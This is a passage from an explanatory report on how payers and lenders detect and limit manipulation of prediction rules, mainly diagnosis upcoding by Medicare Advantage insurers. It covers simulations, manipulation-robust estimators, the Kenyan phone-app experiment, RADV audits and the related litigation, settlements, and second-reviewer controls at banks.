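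Enache and Rose also adjust for diagnoses missing from traditional Medicare's records. They count how often other conditions that should persist from year to year disappear from the records. If 10 per cent disappear, they add 10 percentage points to the share of people in traditional Medicare with the new diagnosis. This adjustment seems much too large for a condition that only 2 or 3 per cent of people newly develop, because traditional Medicare would then appear to record far more new cases than the insurer. A proportional correction would probably make more sense.

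Researchers have no individual records that mark which diagnoses are false, so one research team could not test its measures on real cases of upcoding. The team instead wrote software that creates artificial patients from the illnesses that Americans aged 65 and over reported in a national survey. People answering a survey aren't paid for listing an illness, although they may forget some. The software then adds false diagnoses at a chosen rate and labels them as false.

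In the main simulations, Enache and Rose created a million patients for each programme. They added false diagnoses of heart arrhythmia and severe dementia to 20, 25 or 30 per cent of the eligible patients in Medicare Advantage, and to 5 per cent in traditional Medicare. They also removed up to 15 per cent of all diagnoses from traditional Medicare. The new measure of arrhythmia rose with the amount of upcoding and barely responded to the missing diagnoses. A measure similar to MedPAC's hardly changed when upcoding increased but rose when traditional Medicare recorded fewer diagnoses.

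That comparison is a little unfair to MedPAC's method, which is meant to measure the total effect of coding on payment. Only two of the 115 conditions contained false diagnoses, so any overall average would change very little. The stand-in also counted diagnoses without weighting them by how much they add to payment.

The new measures are better suited to finding diagnoses that deserve a closer look. They cannot show whether a diagnosis is false, and Enache and Rose refer only to "possible upcoding" in real data. An insurer that starts screening all its members for arrhythmia in January would produce the same early rise as one that starts inventing cases.

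Another of their measures compares the most severe form of a disease with the mildest, to see whether insurers are moving patients into more severe categories. They tried it on dementia, but Carlin and colleagues note that the current formula pays the same for all three levels of dementia in the two largest groups of members, so insurers gain nothing by exaggerating its severity for them. Dementia could therefore serve as another check where insurers have no payment to gain. If the measure showed a shift towards severe dementia in those groups, something other than payment would probably be the cause.

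## Prediction rules that allow for manipulation

A payer that suspects inflated diagnosis codes can change its formula without proving that any particular code is false. It can keep the formula secret, refit it often, drop the inputs that are easiest to manipulate, or reduce their weights. It can also estimate how intermediaries will respond to each possible formula and choose the one that will be most accurate after they respond.

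### Secrecy

A prediction rule is hard to game without knowing how it works. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid people in Kenya when a phone app predicted that they had, for example, a high income. When participants knew how the app weighted their behaviour, 75.4 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that increased their payment. When they knew only what the app was predicting, the figure was 38.5 per cent. Most of the individual changes could have been due to chance, but the gap between the two groups is large.

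Each of these challenges lasted less than a week, and someone with more time may do better. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals, then took $30,000 from it in one day. The loan officers at the European bank could likewise retype an applicant's figures until the score passed.

Uncertainty about a prediction rule probably deters an intermediary less than it deters an individual. A person who dislikes risk will put less effort into gaming a rule they only half understand. But an insurer that adds 10,000 codes can accept that many of them will earn nothing, as long as the average code earns more than it costs.

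Secrecy also has legal limits. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Medicare publishes its formula and consults on changes to it, and insurers could hardly prepare their bids without this information.

### Retraining

A decision maker can instead refit the rule regularly to recent data, but those data already contain the response to the old rule. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because heavy traffic is forecast there. Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory in 2020. A payment formula is performative because the weight on diabetes affects how many diabetes codes insurers submit. If the payer refits the formula to those codes, the weight changes, insurers respond to the new weight, and the formula is out of date again.

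This process may settle on a rule that is less accurate than the best one, as in Frankel and Kartik's example. It may also never settle. Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and a rule that measures three of their behaviours. The most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to manipulate, and a random half of the people could manipulate all three with a tenth of the effort the others needed.

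| Rule | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second fit | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third fit | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Fourth fit | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Rule fitted to the expected response | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

When the rule gives a behaviour a high weight, people manipulate it so much that it stops predicting anything, and the next fit drops it from the rule. People then stop manipulating the behaviour, it becomes predictive again, and the following fit restores it. The weight was still rising and falling after a thousand rounds. Each new rule fits the latest data well, so the decision maker gets no warning before using it.

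With these settings, giving everyone the average decision would produce an error of about 10. The refitted rules do far worse, and even the rule in the last row does only moderately better.

Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to show how badly retraining can fail, but it often does better. Using data from every earlier round, rather than only the latest, reduces the swings. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version of the paper, the error fell from 3,961 under the first rule to 626, 8.4 and 4.4 under the next three. After a hundred rounds it was 2.1, close to the 1.9 that their own method reached at once. With manipulation costs estimated from the Kenyan participants, simulated retraining nearly matched their method after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two simulated outcomes, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

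Four rounds can take a long time. A bank has to wait a year or so to see which borrowers default, and Medicare's formula for 2027 is based on spending from 2019. Refitting that formula also can't correct for upcoding by private insurers, because it uses only data from traditional Medicare.

Frequent retraining also takes a lot of resources. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied models already trained on many different tables, which make predictions for a new table from labelled examples. Using real spam emails with simulated manipulation, they found that the time and data needed for retraining rose quickly as manipulation became more frequent. They propose leaving the model unchanged and adding simulated manipulated cases to the examples it predicts from. This takes fewer resources, but a decision maker still has to guess correctly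 how people will manipulate their data.

### Dropping inputs

The simplest defence is to leave out whatever intermediaries can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every input as either freely changeable or impossible to change, when most can be changed with some difficulty. In their Kenyan data, the average battery level of a person's phone was one of the best predictors and one of the easiest to manipulate. In their simulations, rules that used only the behaviours hardest to change were less manipulable but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases no useful predictor remained.

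A short list of inputs does have advantages. Kaur and colleagues cite Rose (2016), which shows that a health payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of its predictive power. A short list is also easier to check. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2013 study of anti-poverty programmes by Niehaus and others, which found that adding poverty indicators can worsen targeting when the officials who apply the rules are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Those officials are intermediaries, so the finding is directly relevant to loan officers and insurers.

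Medicare dropped malnutrition and angina from its formula in 2024. Kronick and colleagues (2025) would exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to higher coding intensity in Medicare Advantage, according to Kaur and colleagues. This would remove any direct reward for reporting those diagnoses but, like the 2024 change, would underpay insurers whose members have them.

Some of the incentive would also move to other diagnoses. If a formula no longer includes diabetes, a regression gives more weight to conditions that often accompany it, such as kidney disease, because they now stand in for the missing diagnosis. Insurers then have more to gain from recording those conditions.

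### Fitting the rule to the expected response

Reducing a weight is less drastic than dropping the input, but the usual statistical methods reduce the wrong weights. LASSO, for example, penalises large weights to avoid fitting random noise, and drops the inputs that add least to the prediction. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with two inputs, where the more predictive input cost an eighth as much to manipulate as the other. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the less predictive input first, leaving a rule that depended entirely on the input people could more easily manipulate.

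Their own method builds the response into the calculation. With one input, ordinary regression chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²

where y is the right decision and x is the input without any manipulation. Their estimator minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where c is the person's manipulation cost and β/c is the change that the weight will induce. (With several inputs, c becomes a matrix that can also allow for one manipulation making another easier.) If everyone has the same c, the weight stays where it was. If costs differ in ways the decision maker cannot see, the method usually lowers the weight, most of all for inputs that are easy to manipulate.

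The decision maker has to resist refitting a rule that allows for manipulation to the data the rule produces. Frankel and Kartik list Google's search ranking and government targeting as cases where a designer can commit to such a rule.

### The experiment in Kenya

To use the estimator, a decision maker has to know how people would behave without any reward and how hard it is for them to change that behavior. Björkegren and colleagues measured both with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, much as Kenyan lenders do when they offer small loans by phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predictions of income, intelligence, marital status and other characteristics.

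In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment regardless of how they used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a random amount for one action, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A larger change in behaviour indicated a lower manipulation cost.

By these estimates, one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would add only about two calls. The average length of calls barely changed. Manipulation was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

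The researchers then compared standard LASSO rules with robust ones fitted to account for how participants were expected to respond. Each rule used at most three inputs so that participants could follow it. The standard rule for income deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.63 cents per call made. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents and gave some weight to evening texts, which were harder to manipulate. It lowered the payment per call only slightly, to 0.54 cents.

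In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they belonged to a particular group. Some saw the exact rule and an earnings calculator, and others saw neither. The table gives the typical error in the payments, measured as the root mean squared error across all characteristics.

| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not know the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
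| Participants knew the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23 per cent and that of the robust rules by 11 per cent. The error of the disclosed robust rules was 9.3 per cent higher than that of the hidden standard rules, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 18 per cent. It comes from the 2025 version and replaces the 2020 version's figure of about 8 per cent.

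Under disclosure, the robust rules' 51-cent advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 19-cent difference for income alone could well be. The 51-cent figure may also overstate the usual benefit, since Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, as they explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

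Phone use was also a weak predictor of some characteristics, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. This reduces the typical error by only about 1.5 per cent compared with paying everyone the average, so even mild gaming can cancel the whole benefit of using a rule.

The participants gamed the app on their own behalf by changing their real phone use. The records stayed accurate, but making more calls does not make someone richer. Gaming the app therefore took mostly time and airtime. An insurer that adds a false code spends money on chart searches and risks punishment, so a payer cannot infer insurers' costs from the Kenyan data. With only a few dozen insurers, a payer can also learn less about how costs vary than it could with 1,557 people.

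A payer can't experiment on insurers in this way, but it might learn something from past changes in weights, such as those in the 2024 formula. The method can start from a rule already in force, but it needs random changes in the weights. Medicare instead changed many of them at once, for reasons connected with coding.

Another possibility is to ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, how much Kenyans would change their phone use for various payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a robust rule based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with measured costs for income, but none of it for intelligence. They suggest that a rule may perform well without precise cost estimates, as long as it avoids putting heavy weights on the inputs that are easiest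 to manipulate. Their own model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but it was good at predicting which rules would do better than others.

### Choosing and shrinking inputs together

Large public programmes rarely rebuild a formula, because officials have to defend every departure from the usual method. Kaur and colleagues therefore study what a payer can achieve with only two ordinary tools, choosing which inputs to keep and shrinking their weights. They shrink the weights with ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Raising λ shrinks all the weights together. The payer fits the rule to honest data but picks the inputs and λ that give the lowest error after manipulation.

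In the earlier example, the true weight on a severity score is 2, H is 4 and the insurer's best response raises every payment by 1 (in thousands of dollars), which adds 1 to the squared error. If the scores have a variance of 1, the best λ is about 0.3. This λ lowers the weight to about 1.54 and the added error to 0.56. Of that error, 0.35 comes from the remaining inflation and 0.21 from underweighting real differences in severity.

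Subtracting 1 from every payment would remove all the added error, as before, but ridge regression on honest data does not make this deduction. Kaur and colleagues prove that no choice of inputs and λ can do better than the best rule without a deduction.

Now suppose there is a second score that nobody can manipulate, and its correlation with the first is 0.98. The table shows the added error with the best λ for each choice of inputs. In the last column, the first score is four times as easy to manipulate.

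| Inputs kept | Added error, H = 4 | Added error, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First score only | 0.56 | 1.84 |
| Both scores | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Second score only | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When H is 4, the payer should keep both scores. Ridge regression divides the weight between them, so the insurer gains less from inflating the first. When H is 1, the payer should drop the first score, but only because the second is a good substitute. Without the second score, the payer should keep the first at a reduced weight, even though it is so easy to manipulate, because dropping it would raise the error from 1.84 to 4.

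The general result covers any number of inputs. For a set S of inputs, with the best λ for that set, the error exceeds that of the best rule without a deduction by at most

−[Γ(all) − Γ(S)] + L(S) + C(S) × δ(S)²

- **Manipulability gain, Γ(all) − Γ(S).** Γ measures how much accuracy a set of inputs loses because of manipulation, counting both the inflation that remains and the worse fit from moving the weights to limit it. In the example, Γ is 0.56 for the first score alone when H is 4. The gain is the part of this loss that the payer avoids by using only the inputs in S.
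- **Predictive loss, L(S).** This is the information in the dropped inputs that the remaining ones cannot replace. It is 4 if the payer drops both scores and 0.16 if it drops only the first.
- **Heterogeneity gap, C(S) × δ(S)².** Ridge regression has a single penalty for all inputs. If some are much easier to manipulate than others, a penalty strong enough for the easy ones shrinks the harmless ones too much. δ measures how far the inputs in S differ in this respect, and C is a multiplier that depends on their weights and on how easy they are to manipulate. The gap explains why keeping both scores works badly when H is 1.

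If all the inputs in S are equally easy to manipulate, δ is zero and ridge regression finds the best rule that S allows, with no deduction. A payer can therefore keep a group of diagnoses that insurers inflate heavily if the group predicts spending well and its diagnoses are about equally easy to inflate. When the law prevents a payer from dropping an input, Kaur and colleagues suggest using audits or stricter reporting rules to make the easiest diagnoses harder to inflate.

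Finding the best set of inputs takes some computing, since 30 inputs allow more than a billion combinations. For each λ, the researchers' method first solves an easier problem in which an input can be partly included. It keeps the inputs with the largest shares, then adds, drops or swaps one input at a time until no such change reduces the error.

### A simulated test on Medicare Advantage

Kaur and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 artificial patients from Enache and Rose's software. Only 30 of Medicare's 115 condition categories appeared in the data, partly because the survey behind the software does not release rare combinations of illnesses. The researchers treated Medicare's published weights as the true cost of each condition. To set how easily each condition could be inflated, they used Kronick and colleagues' figures on how much more often private insurers record it.

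The highlighted rule kept 25 of the 30 categories. Its post-manipulation error was about 40 per cent lower than that of ridge regression on all 30. It also beat Kronick and colleagues' proposal and rules that chose categories only by how well they predicted spending or only by how hard they were to inflate. Choosing categories without shrinking the weights did worse too. Keeping 20 categories gave the lowest error, but the difference between 20 and 25 was tiny.

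Only six of the ten groups that Kronick and colleagues would exclude appeared in the data, and the 25-category rule kept all six while dropping other categories. In this simulation, at least, a payer could keep the most intensely coded diagnoses and still reduce the error by paying less for them.

The result depends on the assumption that manipulation costs are quadratic, the same for every insurer, and known to the payer. The researchers used the same costs to design their rule and to simulate the insurers' response, which gave their rule an advantage over Kronick and colleagues' simpler policy. A real payer would have to estimate the costs and would get some of them wrong.

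Quadratic costs make the insurer's response proportional to the weight. The Kenyan data roughly fit that pattern, although people responded less when the app charged them for an action than when it paid them. Insurers may fit it less well, because once an insurer has hired staff and bought software to search charts, the next thousand codes may cost less than the first thousand.

The third assumption weakens the practical case for the method. If every insurer had the same known costs, Medicare could remove the inflation with a single deduction, without shrinking anything. Shrinking is more attractive when costs are uncertain or vary between insurers, but this test included neither complication.

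The simulation also treats a diagnosis as a quantity that insurers can raise slightly for every patient. That may be reasonable as an average, but in practice some patients get a false code and others don't, which adds errors that the model leaves out. The test does not account for how insurers might respond to lower weights. If Medicare pays less than the true extra cost of a serious illness, insurers again have a reason to avoid people who have it.

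### Asking patients

The second score in the example was useful because the insurer couldn't change it. Patient surveys might provide something similar. Kaur and colleagues mention two 2025 proposals to use survey data in Medicare payment, one by Bellerose and colleagues and one by McWilliams and colleagues. Patients have much less to gain from telling an interviewer they have diabetes than insurers have from reporting it.

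Surveying 35 million people every year would be very expensive, so a payer would probably survey a sample of each insurer's members and adjust the insurer's total payment. The survey could also show how much each insurer inflates its codes, which a uniform deduction doesn't account for. If 25 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen members report diabetes, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect heavy inflation. For an illness that affects 1 per cent of members, the margin is about 0.6 points, more than half the rate. Small insurers might not have enough members for a useful sample.

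The answers would be biased as well. Some people don't know their diagnoses or forget them, and people with dementia may need someone else to answer for them. The sickest members are probably the least likely to respond. A payer could correct for non-response if it were the same for every insurer, but an insurer with many frail members would get fewer responses from them, so its members would look healthier than they are.

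People may also answer a survey less honestly once money depends on it. Banerjee and others (2018), cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. Medicare Advantage members have less reason to misreport, since higher payments reach them only through extra benefits. But their insurer could still influence the answers, for instance by sending members a list of their recorded conditions shortly before the interviews.

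Survey answers are also unlikely to match true severity as closely as the second score did. If their correlation with true severity were 0.7 instead of 0.98, using them alone would add 2.04 to the squared error. That is worse than using only the insurer's own score at a reduced weight, even when that score is very easy to manipulate. With H at 4, using both the survey answers and the insurer's score would lower the added error from 0.56 to about 0.43.

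## Audits, records of entries and pay

A decision maker can also discourage false entries without changing the prediction rule. Audits add a risk of punishment, logs make false entries easier to trace, and changes to pay can reduce the incentive to make them.

### When a false entry pays

An intermediary gains G from a false entry. Someone detects it with probability p, and the intermediary must then pay a total of F, which includes giving back the gain. The average profit is G − pF, so the decision maker must set F above G/p to deter false entries.

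Suppose a false diagnosis code brings an insurer $3,000 and the payer audits 2 per cent of codes. Even if auditors recognise every false code they examine, the penalty has to exceed $3,000/0.02, or $150,000, to make false coding unprofitable on average. An insurer that only has to repay the $3,000 would lose an average of $60 per false code and keep $2,940. If auditors miss half of the false codes they examine, the penalty has to exceed $300,000.

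Penalties under the False Claims Act, the main American law against false billing of the government, can include three times the government's loss. Here that is $9,000, which alone would deter the insurer only if the chance of detection were above one in three. The Act adds a fixed penalty for each false claim, but the government must show that the insurer knew the claims were false or was reckless about whether they were.

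An employee who knows about false entries may report them, so p, the chance of getting caught, can be well above the audit rate. F has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Extending a sample's error rate

An auditor who checks a few members can apply the error rate in that sample to everyone it represents, which lawyers call extrapolation. If 5,000 of an insurer's 50,000 members each have a false code worth $3,000, the insurer has gained $15 million. An auditor who checks 200 members at random will find about 20 false codes, an error rate of about 10%.

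| What the payer recovers | Average refund | Share of the gain the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments for sampled members only | $60,000 | 99.6% |
| Extrapolated overpayments, every insurer audited | $15 million | 0% |
| Extrapolated overpayments, one insurer in ten audited | $1.5 million | 90% |

Extrapolating from a small sample increases the refund, but in the second row the refund only returns the insurer to where it started, so it risks nothing by trying. A modest fine on top of the refund would deter it, whereas in the third row the refund and fine together would have to exceed ten times the gain.

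The estimate is also uncertain. With 20 false codes among 200 members, the true error rate could be from 6 to 14 per cent, so the overpayment could be between about $9 million and $21 million. With only 35 members in the sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. A payer can protect insurers from an unlucky sample by reclaiming only the low end of the range, but dishonest insurers then keep more of their gain.

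### Medicare's diagnosis audits

CMS checks insurers' diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. It selects some of an insurer's members, the insurer sends their medical records, and reviewers look for evidence of each diagnosis that raised the payment. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) describes how CMS chooses members for the audits of 2020 payments. Two predictive models estimate how far an audit would reduce the risk score of each member across the whole programme. Only members in the top quarter on at least one model are eligible, and CMS samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 of them from each contract. An error rate from this sample is valid only for eligible members, because ineligible members probably have fewer unsupported codes.

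CMS used to audit about 60 contracts a year and now intends to audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts, according to the law firm Proskauer. It began the audits for payment year 2020 in March 2026 and plans to start on another payment year every few months, reaching 2025 in April 2027. This moves Medicare from roughly the third row of the table to the second, provided CMS can extrapolate from its audit samples.

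These audits check a code against the medical record, not the patient, so they can catch an insurer that submits a code no doctor wrote down, but not a doctor who wrote down an illness the patient doesn't have. They also don't flag accurate codes that insurers find by searching charts.

### The dispute over extrapolation

In a 2023 rule, CMS decided to extrapolate audit results for payments from 2018 on. It also refused to apply the fee-for-service adjuster, an allowance insurers wanted because traditional Medicare's records contain unsupported codes too.

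Their argument has some merit. Imagine that traditional Medicare records a disease in 100 people, of whom 80 have it and cost an extra $3,000 each. The extra cost is $240,000, or $2,400 per code, so the payment formula pays insurers roughly $2,400 per code. An insurer with the same mix of 80 true and 20 false codes receives $240,000, which matches its patients' extra cost. If an audit then removes the 20 false codes, the insurer receives only $192,000 for the same patients. The argument is much weaker for an insurer whose error rate is far above traditional Medicare's, because an adjuster for traditional Medicare's errors would offset only errors up to that rate.

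When CMS proposed the rule in 2018, it cited a study suggesting that errors in traditional Medicare's data had no material effect on payments. CMS also said an adjuster could create unfairness between audited and unaudited insurers. In the final rule, CMS instead argued that the legal requirement of "actuarial equivalence" between the two programmes didn't apply to audits, and that the adjuster would duplicate the existing deduction for coding intensity.

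Humana, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. The Becker's article *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* reports that the court called CMS's change of reasons for the rule a "surprise switch" that denied the public a proper chance to comment. The actuarial firm Milliman notes that the ruling rests on procedure and does not address the rule's substance. A court could therefore still accept extrapolation if CMS adopted it properly.

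The government appealed. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, told the appeal court that leaving out the adjuster defies sound actuarial practice. According to AGG, the law firm that represented them, economists and health policy scholars filed a brief on the other side that called the audits a critical way to find unsupported codes. The Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for 5 October 2026.

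CMS has said it will comply with the ruling while the ruling remains in effect. It designed the 2020 audits so that it could extrapolate from them, but as of March 2026 it had not decided whether to extrapolate or to collect only the overpayments for sampled members. Until the legal question is settled, insurers can't be sure whether the first row of the table or one of the others applies to them.

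On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed further changes to the audits, which it estimates could bring in about $9 billion per payment year. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026)). CMS had expected only $4.7 billion over ten years from the 2023 rule. The plan to audit every eligible contract may explain part of the difference.

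### The inspector general's findings

The health department's inspector general runs separate audits focused on diagnoses with a high risk of miscoding. In September 2026 it reported that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had frequently exaggerated how ill their members were and had together overcharged Medicare by almost $180 million in 2020 and 2021 (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). HumanaChoice accounted for $131 million (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*) and UnitedHealthcare for at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicaid by $47 million*). The law firm Mintz (2025) says the Texas ruling also affects the inspector general's audits, so Medicare may not be able to collect the full amounts unless the government wins its appeal.

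In another audit, of a HumanaChoice plan, medical records did not support the diagnosis in 207 of 270 sampled cases, and the inspector general estimated the total overpayment at $34.4 million, according to Becker's *Humana Medicare Advantage plan received $34.4M in overpayments*. In May 2026 the inspector general reported finding no support for any of 97 sampled diagnoses of acute stroke, and estimated that such codes had cost Medicare $462 million in 2021, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. In each case a doctor's record listed the stroke, but no hospital record from that year did. Some of those doctors may simply have recorded an old stroke as a new one.

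UnitedHealth says an outside review of its home visits found that patients' medical records supported almost 97 per cent of the diagnoses (Parduhn (2026), in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). This may be consistent with the inspector general's much higher error rates. If 30 of 1,000 diagnoses are unsupported and all 30 are among the 40 riskiest, a random sample will have an error rate of about 3 per cent, while an audit of those 40 will find a rate of 75 per cent. UnitedHealth had an interest in the result of its review, but the inspector general's error rates are just as misleading if they are taken to describe all diagnoses.

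### Settlements

When the government recovers money in a False Claims Act case over diagnosis codes, it usually does so through a settlement. In August 2026 Complete Health, a primary care company in three states, agreed to pay $14.1 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit. The Justice Department said the company had submitted false diagnosis codes for three years (Parduhn (2026), in *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). That month the home care company Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over unsupported codes that raised payments through its contracts with Cigna and Humana (Mukherjee (2026), in *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

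A much larger case shows how a company's ability to pay limits the deterrent effect of penalties. The main health provider in The Villages, a Florida retirement community, told the government that it had been overbilling Medicare for years and then filed for bankruptcy. *For 4 Years, The Villages' Top Health Provider Allegedly Filed False Medicare* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts the bill at $541.5 million. A bankrupt company may never pay that in full, and a larger penalty would not have deterred it any more.

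Proskauer counts nearly $1 billion in civil settlements with Medicare Advantage insurers since 2010 and more than $500 million with providers since 2018. MedPAC puts the cost of coding intensity at $28 billion for 2025. If 5 per cent of that came from false codes, insurers would have gained $1.4 billion from them in one year, more than they have paid in settlements in about 16 years.

Individuals seldom face punishment either. Prosecutors charged a former executive of HealthSun, a Florida insurer, over an alleged scheme to submit false claims. A jury acquitted the executive in 2025, although HealthSun had refunded $53 million. Wrong payments are enough to justify a refund, but a criminal conviction requires proof of what the defendant knew and intended.

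### What audits save and whom to audit

Audits can save far more than they cost. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) studied a Medicare programme in which private contractors reviewed hospital bills for unnecessary care. Every dollar that Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, not from money that Medicare reclaimed, so counting only the refunds would greatly undervalue the programme. Shi found no evidence that going without this care harmed patients.

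Hospitals had higher administrative costs, mostly at the start, when they invested in technology to assess whether care was necessary. The $24 to $29 return does not count those costs. The audits also checked whether patients needed treatment, not whether diagnoses were true, so diagnosis audits may not produce the same return. Spending on audits of Medicare's payments to insurers was $100.7 million in 2023, according to Chang and colleagues, so even a much lower return could justify more of these audits.

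A payer can deter more lying with the same number of audits by choosing whom to audit. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study a decision maker who accepts everyone above a cut-off and can check a limited number of reports. The best policy is to audit with equal probability everyone who could have gained by lying, and nobody else. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 loans and can check 100. If it chooses at random from all of them, each has a 10 per cent chance of being audited, and the penalty needed to deter a $3,000 gain is $30,000. If 800 of the applicants would have passed whatever the officer had entered, the bank can choose its 100 audits from the other 200 instead. Each of those then has a 50 per cent chance of being audited, and the penalty needed falls to $6,000.

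Working out who could have gained by lying is sometimes computationally hard. It is harder for waiting lists, because whether a lie helps one patient depends on everyone else's reports, and the researchers offer only an approximately optimal policy for that case. They also prove that it is hard, even approximately, to determine whether an audit budget can make everyone truthful. Their model covers people who report on themselves. An intermediary with thousands of files is easier to deter in one respect, because a payer that finds one false entry can check the others.

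A later paper by Estornell and others, *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), adds that audits can encourage people to genuinely improve an input instead of lying about it, because audits make lying riskier. For example, a clinic that can no longer safely invent good blood pressure readings has more reason to improve them by treating its patients.

Whether a payer chooses its audits this way or from rankings of likely manipulators, it should keep some of them random, because audits don't deter an intermediary that knows it will never be checked.

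### Logs, second reviewers and pay

Software can cheaply store every version of an entry, including who made it and when. The bank whose loan officers retyped figures until an application passed had such a record but rarely looked at it.

A log of entries helps a bank choose which files to audit. A bank that can audit 200 of its 10,000 files might find 1,000 in which an officer changed a figure after a refusal. If it uses 150 audits on those, each has a 15 per cent chance of being checked, and a penalty of $20,000 is enough to deter a $3,000 gain. The other 9,000 files share 50 audits, so deterring the same gain there would take a penalty of $540,000. Officers who learn how the bank uses the log could avoid leaving a trace by working out a passing figure on paper and typing it only once. Telling officers that the log exists may deter casual manipulation, but it also encourages determined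 officers to evade it in this way.

Another control is to take data entry away from anyone who gains from the entries. The data can come automatically from laboratories and payroll systems, or staff on a fixed salary can enter it. Hiring an outside firm doesn't help if the intermediary chooses the firm and will replace it for finding too few diagnoses.

If the person who gains from a decision has to enter the data for it, someone with different incentives can review the decision. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers earned more for lending more, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. Officers could approve safer-looking loans alone, but they needed a risk manager's approval if the rating was poor or the loan was large relative to the property's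 value. The risk manager saw the documents and could question the officer, but never spoke to the borrower.

Involving risk managers cut defaults by more than half. Among loans for 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value in the later part of the study, 4.36 per cent of those rated 5, which officers could approve alone, defaulted. Rating 6 is worse, but loans with that rating required a risk manager's involvement, and 2.54 per cent of them defaulted. When the bank extended the requirement to more loans in May 2009, defaults fell among the newly covered loans but not among the others.

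An officer could have spoiled this comparison by changing an applicant's figures to avoid the review. The bank had logged the changes, so Berg could instead classify applications by whether the officer's first figures would have required approval, and the effect remained.

A second reviewer helped much less at the Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied than at the lender Berg studied. One reason may be that Berg's risk managers reviewed mortgage applications, which come with income statements and valuations that a reviewer can check. They also decided only whether to lend, and did not have to correct an inflated rating.

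Review denies loans to some good borrowers. The risk managers accepted about 80 per cent of applications. Suppose that 5 of every 100 applicants would default and that rejecting 20 lowers the default rate among the other 80 to 2.5 per cent. Two of those 80 then default, so the 20 rejected applicants include three who would have defaulted and 17 who would have repaid.

Pay can also depend on later outcomes, such as defaults. In the repeated-scoring study, 12.1 per cent of loans that narrowly passed after many trials defaulted, compared with 7.1 per cent of those that passed after few. If an officer earns $100 for each loan, taking back the $100 after a default still leaves an average of $88 on each of the riskier loans. Deducting about $830 per default would reduce that average to about zero and leave the officer about $41 on each of the less risky loans.

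Few officers would accept a job in which one bad loan could cost them more than eight bonuses, especially when a borrower can default through no fault of the officer. Berg cites Cole, Kanz and Klapper, who find that incentives are weaker when pay comes later and when officers' losses are limited. In health care, it is harder to find a suitable outcome to tie pay to. An insurer that lost money whenever a patient's health turned out differently from the recorded diagnoses would have a new reason to avoid patients whose illnesses are hard to predict.

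### The cost to honest intermediaries

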